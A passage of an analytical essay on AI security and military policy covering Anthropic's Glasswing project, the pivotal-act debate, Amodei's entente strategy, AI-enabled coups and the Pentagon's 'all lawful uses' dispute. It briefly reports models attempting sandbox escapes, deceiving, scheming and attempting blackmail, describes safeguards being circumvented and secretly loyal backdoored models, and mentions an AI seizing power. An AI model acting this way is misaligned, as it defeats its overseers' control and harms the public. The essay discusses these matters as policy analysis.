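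Critics count fewer fixes. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, puts the number at 217, and *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) repeated that figure two days later. The counts may differ because Anthropic includes fixes that maintainers released without a public notice. Both counts are small compared with the number of reports.

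Some of the reports were also poor. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, according to VulnCheck. Anthropic says 94% of its reviewed findings were real, but that rate includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. It sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without an outside review, in some cases at the maintainers' request. Anthropic lowered its totals in November after finding that many of its reports duplicated one another, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

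The open-source counts exclude the partners' work on their own code, which was probably easier to repair. Businesses that used Claude Security, a product built on a weaker public model, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks because they did not have to wait for a volunteer. Glasswing has therefore probably done more for large companies than for the volunteers whose code those companies rely on. Anthropic offers $35 million in credits to organisations that help such maintainers, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

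It is harder to say how much danger the repairs removed. VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. Across all software, attackers are known to have used only around 200 of the roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Defenders may have fixed the flaws before attackers could use them, or attackers may never have needed most of them. The developers of OpenSSH, which secures remote logins, have seen several cases in which AI tools identified a flaw and a different researcher later found it independently. An attacker could have found the same flaws, which is one reason to think that repairs matter.

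A patch can also help attackers, because comparing the old code with the new shows what was wrong. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Google found at least one operation that no longer needs a human to turn a new patch into a working attack. This gives users less time to install the patch, though nothing ties the operation to Mythos. Three security organisations warned in a joint report quoted by CyberScoop that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term.

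### Wider release and the June suspension

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that had. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public a week later, nine weeks after the April announcement. Fable 5 used the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5 (the 5.2 versions also share one), but it passed risky requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). From then on, defenders kept their head start only to the extent that the safeguards worked.

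On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, including the defenders who had access to Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

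The government lifted the order on 30 June. By then, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic had trained a new safeguard that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless requests. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had meanwhile been asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

By Buterin's standard, Glasswing is defensive but not decentralised. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. All of them then lost access to its successor because of a single government letter. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run such work. For now, security professionals can apply for three levels of access, and Anthropic still chooses among the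 applicants. It has also kept improving the restricted model. Kovacs' *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 is better at finding flaws and, in controlled tests, tried less often to escape the closed environments that contain it.

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. If any of them releases such a model without safeguards, attackers will have it before most of the open-source flaws found and reported during this head start are fixed.

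### The pivotal act

If defences will not be ready in time, a more drastic option is to stop anyone else from building a dangerous system. In the timeline above, this would prevent what happens in month 12 instead of bringing the repairs forward. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was among the first to work on AI alignment, calls such a step a pivotal act.

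In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky assumes that a superintelligence outside human control would kill everyone. He argues that the first developers to build a very powerful AI might manage to control it, but others would soon build their own, and eventually one of them would lose control and everyone would die despite the first group's caution. So while only one or a few groups have such a system, they must use it to stop the rest, which he calls a "pivotal act". His usual example is to "burn all GPUs", meaning the AI would destroy the specialised chips on which other AI systems run. He says he does not advocate this and uses it to convey roughly how much power a pivotal act would take. He doubts that anything much milder would work, because any AI powerful enough to stop the others would also be powerful enough to be dangerous.

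Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, replied in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that planning such an act does harm long before anyone can carry it out. If a company's rivals learn that it will shut them down by force once it gets far enough ahead, they have a reason to cut testing and keep their safety research to themselves to avoid falling behind. Governments have a reason to seize the company. The plan therefore makes a careless race more likely, which is what it was supposed to prevent. Critch would rather see restraint come from a process involving many parties, including institutions outside the companies.

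A defender of pivotal acts could answer that companies already race for profit, so the plan adds little to that race, and that a broad agreement will come too late. The suspension of June 2026 partly supports each side. The US government stopped a new model three days after its release, so institutions can act fast. But it acted over a finding that Anthropic considered minor and reversed itself within three weeks, and an American export order cannot stop a laboratory in another country from training its own model.

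Critch's objection seems stronger while the leading companies are as close together as they were in late 2026. A company a few weeks ahead probably could not disable its rivals before they responded, but it could certainly frighten them by planning to do so.

### Whether a pivotal act would be benevolent or military

Yudkowsky wants everyone to survive, including the people whose chips the AI would destroy, but those people would still experience an attack. The chips are in other countries' data centres, hospitals and banks may depend on them, and their owners would not have agreed to their destruction. A government that saw its computers failing could not tell a protective strike from the start of a conquest, and if it had nuclear weapons, it might use them before it found out.

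Consent and force are better guides here than motive. Suppose the major powers sign a treaty against building dangerous systems and use AI tools to check compliance. Their goal is the same as Yudkowsky's, but this is the kind of coordination Forethought hopes for. If a company instead secretly sabotages a foreign rival's training run, it may hurt nobody, but the rival's government would probably call it a cyberattack. Repairing your own software, or giving the repair away, requires nothing from a rival.

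By this test, a pivotal act like Yudkowsky's example is a military act with a protective purpose. It would also need military means, because an AI would need about as much power to destroy every advanced chip in the world, against the will of the states that own them, as the weaponry Bostrom imagined for disarming a nuclear state. A developer who prepared for such an act would be building the kind of capability that proponents of the protective view want to keep from spreading, and everyone else would have to trust that developer to use it once and then stop.

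## The case for military use by democracies, with a few uses excluded

A democracy that refuses to arm itself with AI cannot make an autocracy do the same. If early superintelligent systems decide wars, that democracy might be unable to defend itself. People who hold this view want democracies to use such systems for defence, but to rule out a few uses that would make them resemble the states they fear. Dario Amodei has argued for this at the greatest length. He has a commercial interest in it, since his company, Anthropic, has supplied AI to the US military.

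### The entente strategy

Amodei first set out the plan in *Machines of Loving Grace*, the 2024 essay that also contains his forecasts for medicine. He and the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, call the plan the "entente". The physicist Max Tegmark attacks it in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), quoting the key passage of Amodei's essay at length.

Under the plan, a coalition of democracies would try to gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one. It would secure its own supply of chips, scale up its models quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that joined, and back that offer with military superiority. As more countries joined, adversaries would eventually be better off giving up the contest than forgoing the benefits and facing a stronger opponent. Amodei hoped for an "eternal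 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a more urgent version of the argument a few months earlier in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought human-level AI by 2027 was strikingly plausible, that superintelligence would follow soon after, and that a lead of a year or two might then be militarily decisive. He also valued a lead for safety, because a comfortable one would let a country slow down when its systems became dangerous, which it probably wouldn't do if it were only two months ahead.

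Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), imagines a data centre that does the work of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million assigned to weapons research, 10 million to making drones and 10 million to intelligence. He thinks a country three years behind in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing American marines of the Second World War. This may overstate how quickly AI capability becomes military power. Drones need factories and raw materials, so a three-year lead in AI could produce a much shorter lead in weapons.

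In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argues that nuclear deterrence may not protect a country from an attacker with very capable AI. The AI might find ways to track nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. The attacker might also take over the country through surveillance and propaganda, with no clear moment at which retaliation would make sense. Amodei admits that all of this may be infeasible but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that.

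He argues similarly that drones would stop drones, and better security would stop hackers, only if the defender's AI were about as capable as the attacker's. Since each generation of AI can help build the next, a country that falls behind might never catch up.

### Four tools and two red lines

Amodei is most afraid of the Chinese Communist Party, because China combines advanced AI with an autocratic government and an existing surveillance state. He ranks democracies with advanced AI second, above other undemocratic countries that host large data centres and above AI companies such as his own. He compares a democracy's AI arsenal to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it.

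Amodei's rule is that democracies should use AI for national defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He presumably means to exclude the practices that make a state autocratic, which are mostly things a government does to its own people, and not every weapon that autocracies also have, such as tanks. He applies the rule to four tools.

| Tool | What Amodei fears | Legitimate use he sees | His position in January 2026 |
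|---|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous weapons | Millions or billions of armed drones that could defeat any army or follow every citizen | Defending a country such as Ukraine or Taiwan | Allow, with great caution and oversight |
| Mass surveillance | A system that reads all communications and lists everyone who disagrees with the government | None against a country's own population | Forbid at home |
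| Personalised propaganda | An AI agent that knows someone for years and gradually shapes all their opinions | None | Forbid |
| Strategic advice | A "virtual Bismarck" that plans how to seize power | Better strategy against autocracies | Allow, with oversight |

Amodei does not think existing law is enough, and surveillance is one example. He thinks the US constitution would probably let the government record every conversation held in public. Until recently nobody could have listened to so many recordings, but an AI system could transcribe them all and estimate how loyal each citizen is. He would support new civil liberties legislation against this, or perhaps a constitutional amendment.

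Autonomous weapons are harder to classify because they are useful against an invader. Amodei mainly fears that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

By June 2026 Amodei had made his call for oversight more specific. He proposed that governments ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, ideally including use by the police. Weapons used against foreign enemies, and any AI that coordinates them, should have to respond to court orders and legislation as well as to senior officers. A court or legal review panel might hold an off switch, and developers could train the systems to seek out and obey legitimate authority. He would also give anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government the right to use AI at least as capable as the government's own.

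An off switch is useful only if someone can press it in time. Judges may need days to hear a case, but a coup can be over within a day. The switch would also be a target for an enemy, who could use it to disarm the country. A system trained to obey legitimate authority could react faster, but in a coup both sides usually claim to be the legitimate authority.

There is no comparable rule for strategic advice. If a president asks a model how to stay in office after losing an election, there may be no weapons order for a court to block. The same model might also give legitimate advice on defending Taiwan.

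Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon was partly about fully autonomous weapons. These are not one of Amodei's two red lines, but he also argues against rushing into them before proper safeguards exist, so his position is compatible with the company's.

### Why a coup has needed many people

The way people have seized power in the past helps explain the reason for restricting a democracy's own government. Soldiers have to surround the parliament, technicians have to keep the electricity on, and officials have to carry out the new rulers' orders, and any of them can refuse. When Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow in August 1991, their attempt collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building.

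Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this protection by replacing the people who might refuse. They describe three conditions that would make a coup easier.

One risk is that a head of state could have military and government AI systems built to obey him personally instead of the law. As those systems took over work from soldiers and civil servants, he would need fewer people to agree with him.

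The loyalty could also be secret. Someone at an AI company might train a model to serve them but behave normally in tests. If the armed forces then bought the model, they would be installing the plotter's agents themselves. A model that helped build its successor might also pass the loyalty on. The plotter would not need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when nobody else intervened.

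The last condition is exclusive access. If a few executives or officials have a system far better than anyone else's, they can use it to plan, to break into military networks or to design weapons, and nobody outside the group can match them.

Under these conditions, plotters could seize power by taking control of an existing military through its AI systems or by building their own force, for example with drones made in factories that need few workers. An elected leader could also dismantle democracy gradually, using AI to watch opponents and to run ministries whose staff would otherwise have resisted.

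Davidson and his co-authors propose limits on government that mostly concern who commands AI systems. Government AI should not serve partisan interests. Armed forces should buy AI from several suppliers so that one hidden loyalty cannot spread through all their systems. No single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. They also want governments to require developers to build models that refuse to help with coups and to audit those models for secret loyalties.

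Suppose that 2,000 armed drones could hold a capital city and that no officer may command more than 500. At least four officers would have to conspire to seize the city, and any of them could betray the others. But the limit would not restrain a president who outranks them all and gives them the same order. To stop the president, either the officers must be willing to refuse or the drones must be built to reject unlawful commands.

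Amodei's red lines would not be enough on their own to prevent this. A country could avoid mass surveillance and propaganda and still lose its democracy to whoever controls the drones that guard its border. Addressing his worry that too few people could control such weapons requires a rule about command, like the cap on what one person may direct.

A coup of this kind might not leave the plotters in charge. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter points out that people who use AI to seize power have to trust it and cannot easily use other humans to control it. This would make it much easier for a system with its own goals to take power instead.

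### Tegmark's objection that nobody would win

Tegmark makes a similar argument about whole countries. He calls the entente a "suicide race" because people are closer to building artificial general intelligence than to controlling it, so everyone loses once either side finishes. In an arms race, he says, the winner ends up better off than the loser. He also thinks that if the West races, China almost certainly will too, and both will neglect safety to finish first.

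He gives reasons to doubt that anyone will solve the control problem in time. Most work on alignment has trained language models not to say harmful things, which does not show what goals they have. He compares this to teaching a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. The first general systems will probably combine a language model with memory, databases and other software, and research on controlling such combinations had barely begun when he wrote. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish an actual plan.

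Much of the disagreement comes down to two probabilities. Let *p* be the chance that the democracies lose control of their own AI if they race. Let *q* be the chance that, if they hold back, an autocracy builds the system and the result is just as bad, whether through tyranny or through its own loss of control. If nothing else matters, racing is better only when

p < q.

A commenter on Tegmark's essay put Amodei's estimate of the risk of doom (*p*) at 5 to 25%, and guessed that Amodei would put the risk of permanent authoritarianism if nobody intervened (*q*) at 50 to 75%. Racing looks clearly better on those numbers. Tegmark considers it highly unlikely that anyone will find a way to control such a system in time, so his *p* is close to 1. Almost no value of *q* could then justify the race.

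These probabilities are guesses, and *q* also depends on what the democracies do. Tegmark expects the United States and China each to restrain their own developers because neither government wants to be overthrown by a machine, much as each regulates medicines for its own benefit. Amodei expects authoritarian countries to "simply keep going" because the military and economic gains are so large, and he sees no way to enforce a halt.

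Tegmark has since described a camp within AI safety that wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members typically argue that superintelligence is inevitable, so their own company or country should build it. This argument depends on the claim of inevitability, which is often made by people who are themselves trying to build superintelligence.

Amodei is more cautious about control than Tegmark's description of the strategy might suggest. He rejects the idea that powerful AI will inevitably seek power, which he regards as a vague theoretical argument that people have mistaken for proof. He says that models absorb many humanlike personalities from their training data rather than pursuing one fixed goal. But he reports that models have deceived, schemed and attempted blackmail, and he accepts that careful development is in "genuine tension" with staying ahead of autocracies.

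Amodei's solution is to slow the autocracies down by denying them chips for a few years, which would give democracies time to build AI more carefully. This answers part of Tegmark's objection, because the side that is ahead no longer has to cut corners to stay there. But companies also race one another, and the leading American developers are so close together that a national lead of two years gives none of them time to slow down unless they all do. Amodei would handle this with industry standards and regulation inside the democracies. In January he complained that US policymakers had largely rejected even modest proposals of this kind, although by June he found them more willing to act.

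Tegmark wants countries to go ahead with "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps with specific goals, and he counts today's military systems as tools because commanders do not want to lose control of them. A democracy could accept his whole argument and keep Maven. But it could not try to build a general system before anyone knows how to control one, and that attempt is central to the entente.

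### Nationalism and the security dilemma

*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an essay in the American magazine Current Affairs, criticizes the division of the world into democracies and autocracies. The essay argues that a government's danger to other countries depends on how aggressive it is, rather than on how it treats its own people, which is what "autocracy" describes. By that measure, it argues, the United States has a far worse record than China, from Vietnam to the wars that followed the September 11 attacks. Amodei himself says that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of their government's AI.

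The war in Iran gives this objection some support. Amodei's examples of countries that need AI for defence are Ukraine and Taiwan, but in Iran the United States used AI in a war it had helped to begin.

A supporter of the entente can answer that a peaceful record is a poor guarantee, because a decisive lead might last for decades and nobody knows who will govern China by then. This is fair, but it also applies to the United States, and Amodei's fear of abuse by democracies suggests that he knows this. He also notes that China exports surveillance technology to other autocracies, so its methods of repression spread abroad.

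Current Affairs also warns that the entente could produce the war it is meant to prevent. The name recalls the alliances of 1914, which turned a local conflict into a world war. The essay accuses Amodei of ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country arms to defend itself, its neighbour mistakes this for preparation to attack and arms too, and both end up less safe.

The June version of the plan is somewhat less like 1914, because Amodei would let any country join that meets the coalition's standards, even if it is not a natural ally. He hopes the whole world will eventually join. Members would keep full authority over their own affairs but would have to reject AI-powered repression, a condition that China's ruling party would probably see as a threat to its hold on power. While China stayed outside, it would face a coalition jointly building AI-powered drones and withholding the chips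 China needs to match them. Chinese planners would have good reason to prepare for the worst, whatever the coalition's motives, so the security dilemma remains a serious problem for the plan.

### What the exclusions leave open

A government could respect all of these exclusions and still use AI for nearly everything an army does. It could plan campaigns, design missiles, attack foreign computer networks and choose targets for a person to approve. The ban on surveillance covers only a country's own population, so it doesn't protect foreigners. Amodei wants democracies' intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", which might well involve reading many foreigners' messages.

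The exclusions would not have prevented the strike on the school in Minab either, because the public account of it involves no fully autonomous weapon, domestic surveillance or propaganda.

The best reason for keeping the list short is that Amodei's exclusions are meant only to stop a government from using AI to make itself permanent. The laws of war already apply to acts such as a strike on a school. Voters can remove a government that fights a bad war, but they may never get the chance to remove one that has used AI to rig the vote or crush the opposition. People who disagree about particular wars may also find it easier to agree on a short list than on a complete code for military AI.

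Excluding fully autonomous weapons still restricts less than it seems to, because a weapon stops being fully autonomous as soon as a person approves each attack, even if that person takes five seconds and always approves what the machine recommends. In the Iran war, US forces struck a target about every four minutes, day and night. Many teams shared that work, so the figure does not show how long anyone spent on each target. Amodei's proposals would put fully autonomous weapons under the oversight of courts and commanders, but they do not specify how much checking a human decision requires.

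## The case for letting governments decide within the law

Any list of forbidden uses needs someone to interpret it, for example to decide how closely a person must check a target before a weapon stops being fully autonomous. People who hold this view want elected governments to make such decisions within the law and do not want the companies that build the systems to overrule them. They favour "all lawful uses", a contract standard that lets a government customer use a model for anything the law does not forbid.

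The argument has been mostly American because the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has adopted this standard as policy.

### The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), which describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". Under the strategy, commanders should get the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive requirements that do not come from statute. Hegseth thinks the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

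Under the heading of responsible AI, the strategy directs the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Officials had 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Three days after the strategy was issued, Hegseth gave a speech defining responsible AI as truthful AI that the department uses securely and within the laws that govern it. He said he would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars", according to Air University, an Air Force institution that quotes the speech.

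The strategy also sets up seven projects. One, Agent Network, is meant to develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. Another, Open Arsenal, is meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".

A complaint by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, centres on work of this kind. In a CNBC interview on 20 November 2026, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk. That finding bars the company's products from defence work, and courts have ruled both for and against it. Michael said Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, and asked who is in the department's supply chain "besides weapons developers".

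His list is longer than the two exclusions Anthropic says it insisted on, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It resembles Anthropic's general usage policy, which, as Breaking Defense quotes it, prohibits customers from designing weapons, or from tracking people without their consent for purposes that include "battlefield management applications". But Amodei said in CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* that the company accepted 98 or 99% of the uses the department wanted, and Central Command could hardly have used Claude to identify targets if the general policy had applied to it in full.

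### Why elected officials should decide

Voters can remove a president, and courts can block an unlawful order, but the public cannot remove the head of an AI company. Ben Thompson builds on this point in *Anthropic and Alignment*, published in his technology newsletter Stratechery in early March 2026. He asks what standard should decide which uses of AI are allowed, if not laws passed by an elected Congress.

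Thompson also quotes Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, who argues that even a short list of exclusions gives real power to whoever interprets it. For example, a supplier might permit autonomous weapons only for defence. If a navy then uses an autonomous system to protect ships stationed off the coast of a country that regards them as a threat, somebody has to decide whether that is defence. Luckey thinks someone voters can replace should make that decision. He has an interest in the answer because he sells weapons to the government, but his example is a good one.

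Commanders also need to know that their tools will work. A rifle's maker has no say over it after the sale, but an AI company trains its model to refuse certain requests, updates it, and may be able to cut off access. In WTOP News' *Pentagon's chief tech officer says he clashed with AI company Anthropic* (2026), Michael says he needs a "reliable, steady partner" who won't "wig out in the middle". According to Fortune (2026), he also worried that a rogue developer might "poison the model" so that it failed the military. A contract clause would not prevent this sabotage, because the saboteur would ignore it.

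Even a conversation about a military operation can cause alarm. After US forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, an Anthropic official discussed the raid with a Palantir executive. According to a Semafor report that Thompson quotes, the executive took the discussion as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied that it had objected.

The war in Iran is some evidence that Anthropic would not have pulled out halfway. The Pentagon kept using Claude in the war after the talks had collapsed, when the company had the most reason to make trouble. One case is no guarantee, and a commander has to plan for what a supplier might do. Because a commander can plan around a written exclusion but not a sudden objection, the need for reliability counts more heavily against a supplier who judges each operation than against one who states two limits at the start. Luckey's example weakens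 this distinction, because a vague limit may need interpreting in the middle of a battle.

Another reason is competition with rival states. China's armed forces are unlikely to wait for a software company's permission, and Michael came to see Anthropic's restrictions as an irrational obstacle to competing with them. If only democracies let suppliers refuse certain uses, they will go without capabilities that their rivals have.

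Defenders of the view add that the law already forbids the worst uses. The US constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, and the laws of war prohibit deliberate attacks on civilians, whether or not a soldier uses AI. A supplier's limit therefore seems unnecessary if it only repeats the law, and if it goes further, the company is making rules that no legislature has passed. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, called the request to use Anthropic's AI for all lawful purposes "simple" and "common-sense" (Salcedo, 2026, *Pentagon's Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense*).

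A limit that repeats the law can still have an effect, because it gives the supplier grounds to stop work if the supplier thinks the government is breaking the law, without waiting for a court to agree. The Pentagon does not want suppliers to have those grounds.

### Three separate claims

People who defend all lawful uses often run three claims together:

- Companies should not set policy on how governments use AI.
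- Current law is adequate.
- Nobody should rule out a lawful use in advance.

Someone who agrees that companies should not set policy can still reject the rest of this case and ask Congress to legislate. If Congress made it illegal for agencies to analyse purchased location records of Americans without a warrant, a contract for all lawful uses would exclude that analysis without any company having to demand it.

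Several people who reject a corporate veto also want further limits. Thompson favours new laws on surveillance. An opinion article on Fox News argues that no private corporation should hold "an effective veto" over national defence, but proposes "firm boundaries" on what the military may delegate to autonomous systems.

OpenAI's position is more mixed. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the company's principles of July 2026 call for companies to help inform such decisions, "not make them alone", and support legislation on the highest-risk military uses. But OpenAI says its contracts with the department forbid mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and making high-stakes automated decisions. Those terms are hard to reconcile with Hegseth's order, unless the department thinks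 they only restate existing law.

Even Anthropic accepted in February that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". But it disputed that declining to supply a product for two uses amounts to making a military decision.

### A supplier may decline to sell

A supplier that refuses a sale is not giving the military an order, though President Trump accused Anthropic of trying to make the military obey "their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution" (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2026). Several drug companies refuse to supply American prisons with drugs for executions, and this does not give them control over criminal justice. The government can look for another seller, and OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work on the day Hegseth moved against Anthropic.

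Michael replies that a company may stay out of defence but may not bring its own policies into the supply chain. In March he said that preferences "baked into the model" could leave soldiers with ineffective weapons and body armour, according to Outlook Business' *Pentagon Defends US Govt's Decision to Label Anthropic as ‘Supply Chain Risk’*. He added that the department does not interfere with firms outside its supply chain. He does not oppose safeguards in general, and said in June that AI companies have a responsibility to protect their models from exploitation, as Stassis (2026) reports in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*.

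This position would be moderate on its own, but Hegseth had announced in February that no military contractor could do any commercial business with Anthropic. A right to decline means little if a company loses its other customers by using it. Thompson observed that the ban would devastate a company that relies on Amazon, Microsoft and Google for computing, and that it seemed to exceed Hegseth's legal authority, which covers only work on government contracts.

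Thompson's second reply starts from Amodei's comparison of selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If AI is that powerful, Thompson reasons, its maker is building a power base that could rival the US military. No government would tolerate a private company that owned nuclear weapons and dictated terms for their use. He concludes that Anthropic must accept a subordinate position, or the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei. Wiblin, a podcast host who sets out to answer this argument, considers it the most influential one for the view that Anthropic was foolish to resist.

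This prediction is plausible, but it does little to justify the government's position, which has to be justified separately by the democratic argument. Thompson himself says the prediction has nothing to do with believing in American democracy, and it would apply just as well to a company that defied a dictator.

The right to decline also carries less weight as the number of suppliers falls. In late 2026 three American companies had models of similar strength, so the Pentagon could replace one of them. If a single company had the only early superintelligent system, its refusal would come close to a veto over national policy, and the government would have its best reason to insist on access. That access would also give the government a power no other buyer could match, so the limits on its own conduct would matter more.

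### The law may lag behind

Amodei's main example of a gap in the law is that agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing from companies without a warrant. He told CBS that having AI analyse such data in bulk "isn't illegal" and was never useful before. A contract that allows all lawful uses would permit this analysis.

Thompson largely agrees that AI removes a practical limit on surveillance. He would respond with new laws and stronger oversight, because he thinks letting an unelected executive decide would lead to an even more despotic future.

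That argument addresses who should close the gap, but not what happens until they do. Under Hegseth's strategy, a new model can reach the armed forces within a month of its release, and Congress rarely legislates that fast. Some existing limits are also policies rather than laws. The rule that a person must select every target in Maven is Pentagon policy, so the department could relax it without a vote in Congress. A contract that permits anything lawful would then permit more than it did when both sides signed it.

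"The government" is also several bodies, which may disagree. In a letter to Hegseth, the Office of Rep. Whitesides (2026) complained that the ultimatum to Anthropic was "sidestepping Congress's oversight". Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that by September the administration was not entirely in agreement about the company either. Someone who trusts elected officials to decide still has to say whether that means the president, who can act in a day, or Congress, which makes the law.

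### A government may be the abuser

Michael bases his case against ruling out uses in advance on two examples. In one, the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, and a human operator may be unable to tell what to shoot at. In the other, a laser shoots down drones over a base while the soldiers sleep. He asks who could object to that. He says the military is developing procedures that allow different levels of autonomy depending on the risk.

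Both examples are persuasive, and a ban on every autonomous weapon would probably forbid them. But neither involves a machine choosing which people to kill, so Congress could prohibit autonomous attacks on people and still allow missile defence. Anthropic did not ask for a permanent ban, and said it had offered to work with the department to make the models more reliable.

Risk-based procedures protect people only if those who write them can be trusted. A government that wanted to use AI against its own population would be judging the risk of its own plans. Rules made in advance are most useful against such a government, because it has to break them openly or find a way around them. Some elected officials want such rules. Senator Edward Markey, for example, wrote in a letter to Hegseth that decisions to use deadly force "must remain in human hands" (Office of Sen. Markey, 2026).

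Luckey would answer that a democracy has to trust its voters to replace leaders who abuse their power, and that they cannot vote out a company that does the same. This is a good reason not to rely on companies, but it assumes that voters know what their government is doing, and surveillance programmes are usually secret. Thompson recalls Edward Snowden's disclosures, which he takes as evidence that the National Security Agency can be "aggressive and creative" in deciding what is legal. He writes that one might have hoped telephone companies would take a stand like Anthropic's. To do that, the companies would have had to second-guess what an elected government considered lawful, which is what he criticises Anthropic for doing.

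Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official for AI policy, attributes the dispute to mutual distrust in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic digs in on maintaining guardrails against the unethical use*. He says Anthropic doubted the Pentagon would always use the technology appropriately, while the Pentagon doubted Anthropic would allow every relevant use. CBS's interviewer told Amodei that the Pentagon claimed to have agreed to both restrictions in principle. If so, the two sides may have disagreed more about who would decide doubtful cases than about which uses were wrong.

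A law would give that decision to the courts, which neither side controls. It would also apply to any model the department bought, whereas Anthropic's refusal restricted only Claude. But judges, officials and soldiers would still have to be willing to enforce the law against their own government.

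## The case for international prohibitions

A national law restrains only one government, and that government may refuse to pass it if its rivals do not have to obey the same rule. Supporters of international prohibitions want the limits to apply to every country. Some would ban particular uses of AI, mainly autonomous killing and mass surveillance. Others think no list of banned uses could make a superintelligent system safe, and would ban building one until people know how to control it.

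### Bans on particular uses

The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. It urges governments to agree on enforceable prohibitions by the end of 2026. The call had over 200 signatories at its launch (Jackson, 2025, *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late*) and now has more than 300, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Anthropic's chief information security officer and several leading Chinese researchers.

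The organisers give examples of red lines without endorsing any specific one. These include a ban on weapons that kill people "without meaningful human control and clear human accountability" and a ban on using AI for mass surveillance or social scoring, in which a government rates its citizens' behaviour.

Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, wants a treaty that keeps the use of force under human control. The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed more detailed rules since 2021. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot adequately predict. It would restrict the rest, for example by limiting them to targets that are military by nature and to places without civilians. These rules would probably allow the missile defence and the anti-drone laser in Emil Michael's examples, because they target missiles and drones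 rather than people.

The moral argument is that a weapon that picks its own targets reduces a person to a pattern in sensor data, which Stop Killer Robots calls "digital dehumanisation". Nobody considers whether that particular person should die. If the weapon mistakes a farmer's spade for a rifle, it may be hard to hold anyone responsible, because neither the commander nor the programmer chose the target.

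A defender of autonomous weapons can argue that frightened or exhausted soldiers also kill civilians, and that a machine might do it less often. If so, a ban would lead to some additional civilian deaths. Supporters of a ban could accept this and still worry that a government that needs few soldiers can attack more people with less political backlash.

International prohibitions could also reduce the risk of accidental war. If two hostile countries deploy weapons that react within seconds, a faulty sensor could start a battle before either government knows about it. Neither country can safely give up such weapons alone, but both might be safer if neither had them. The leaders of the United States and China accepted a similar point in 2024, when they agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons.

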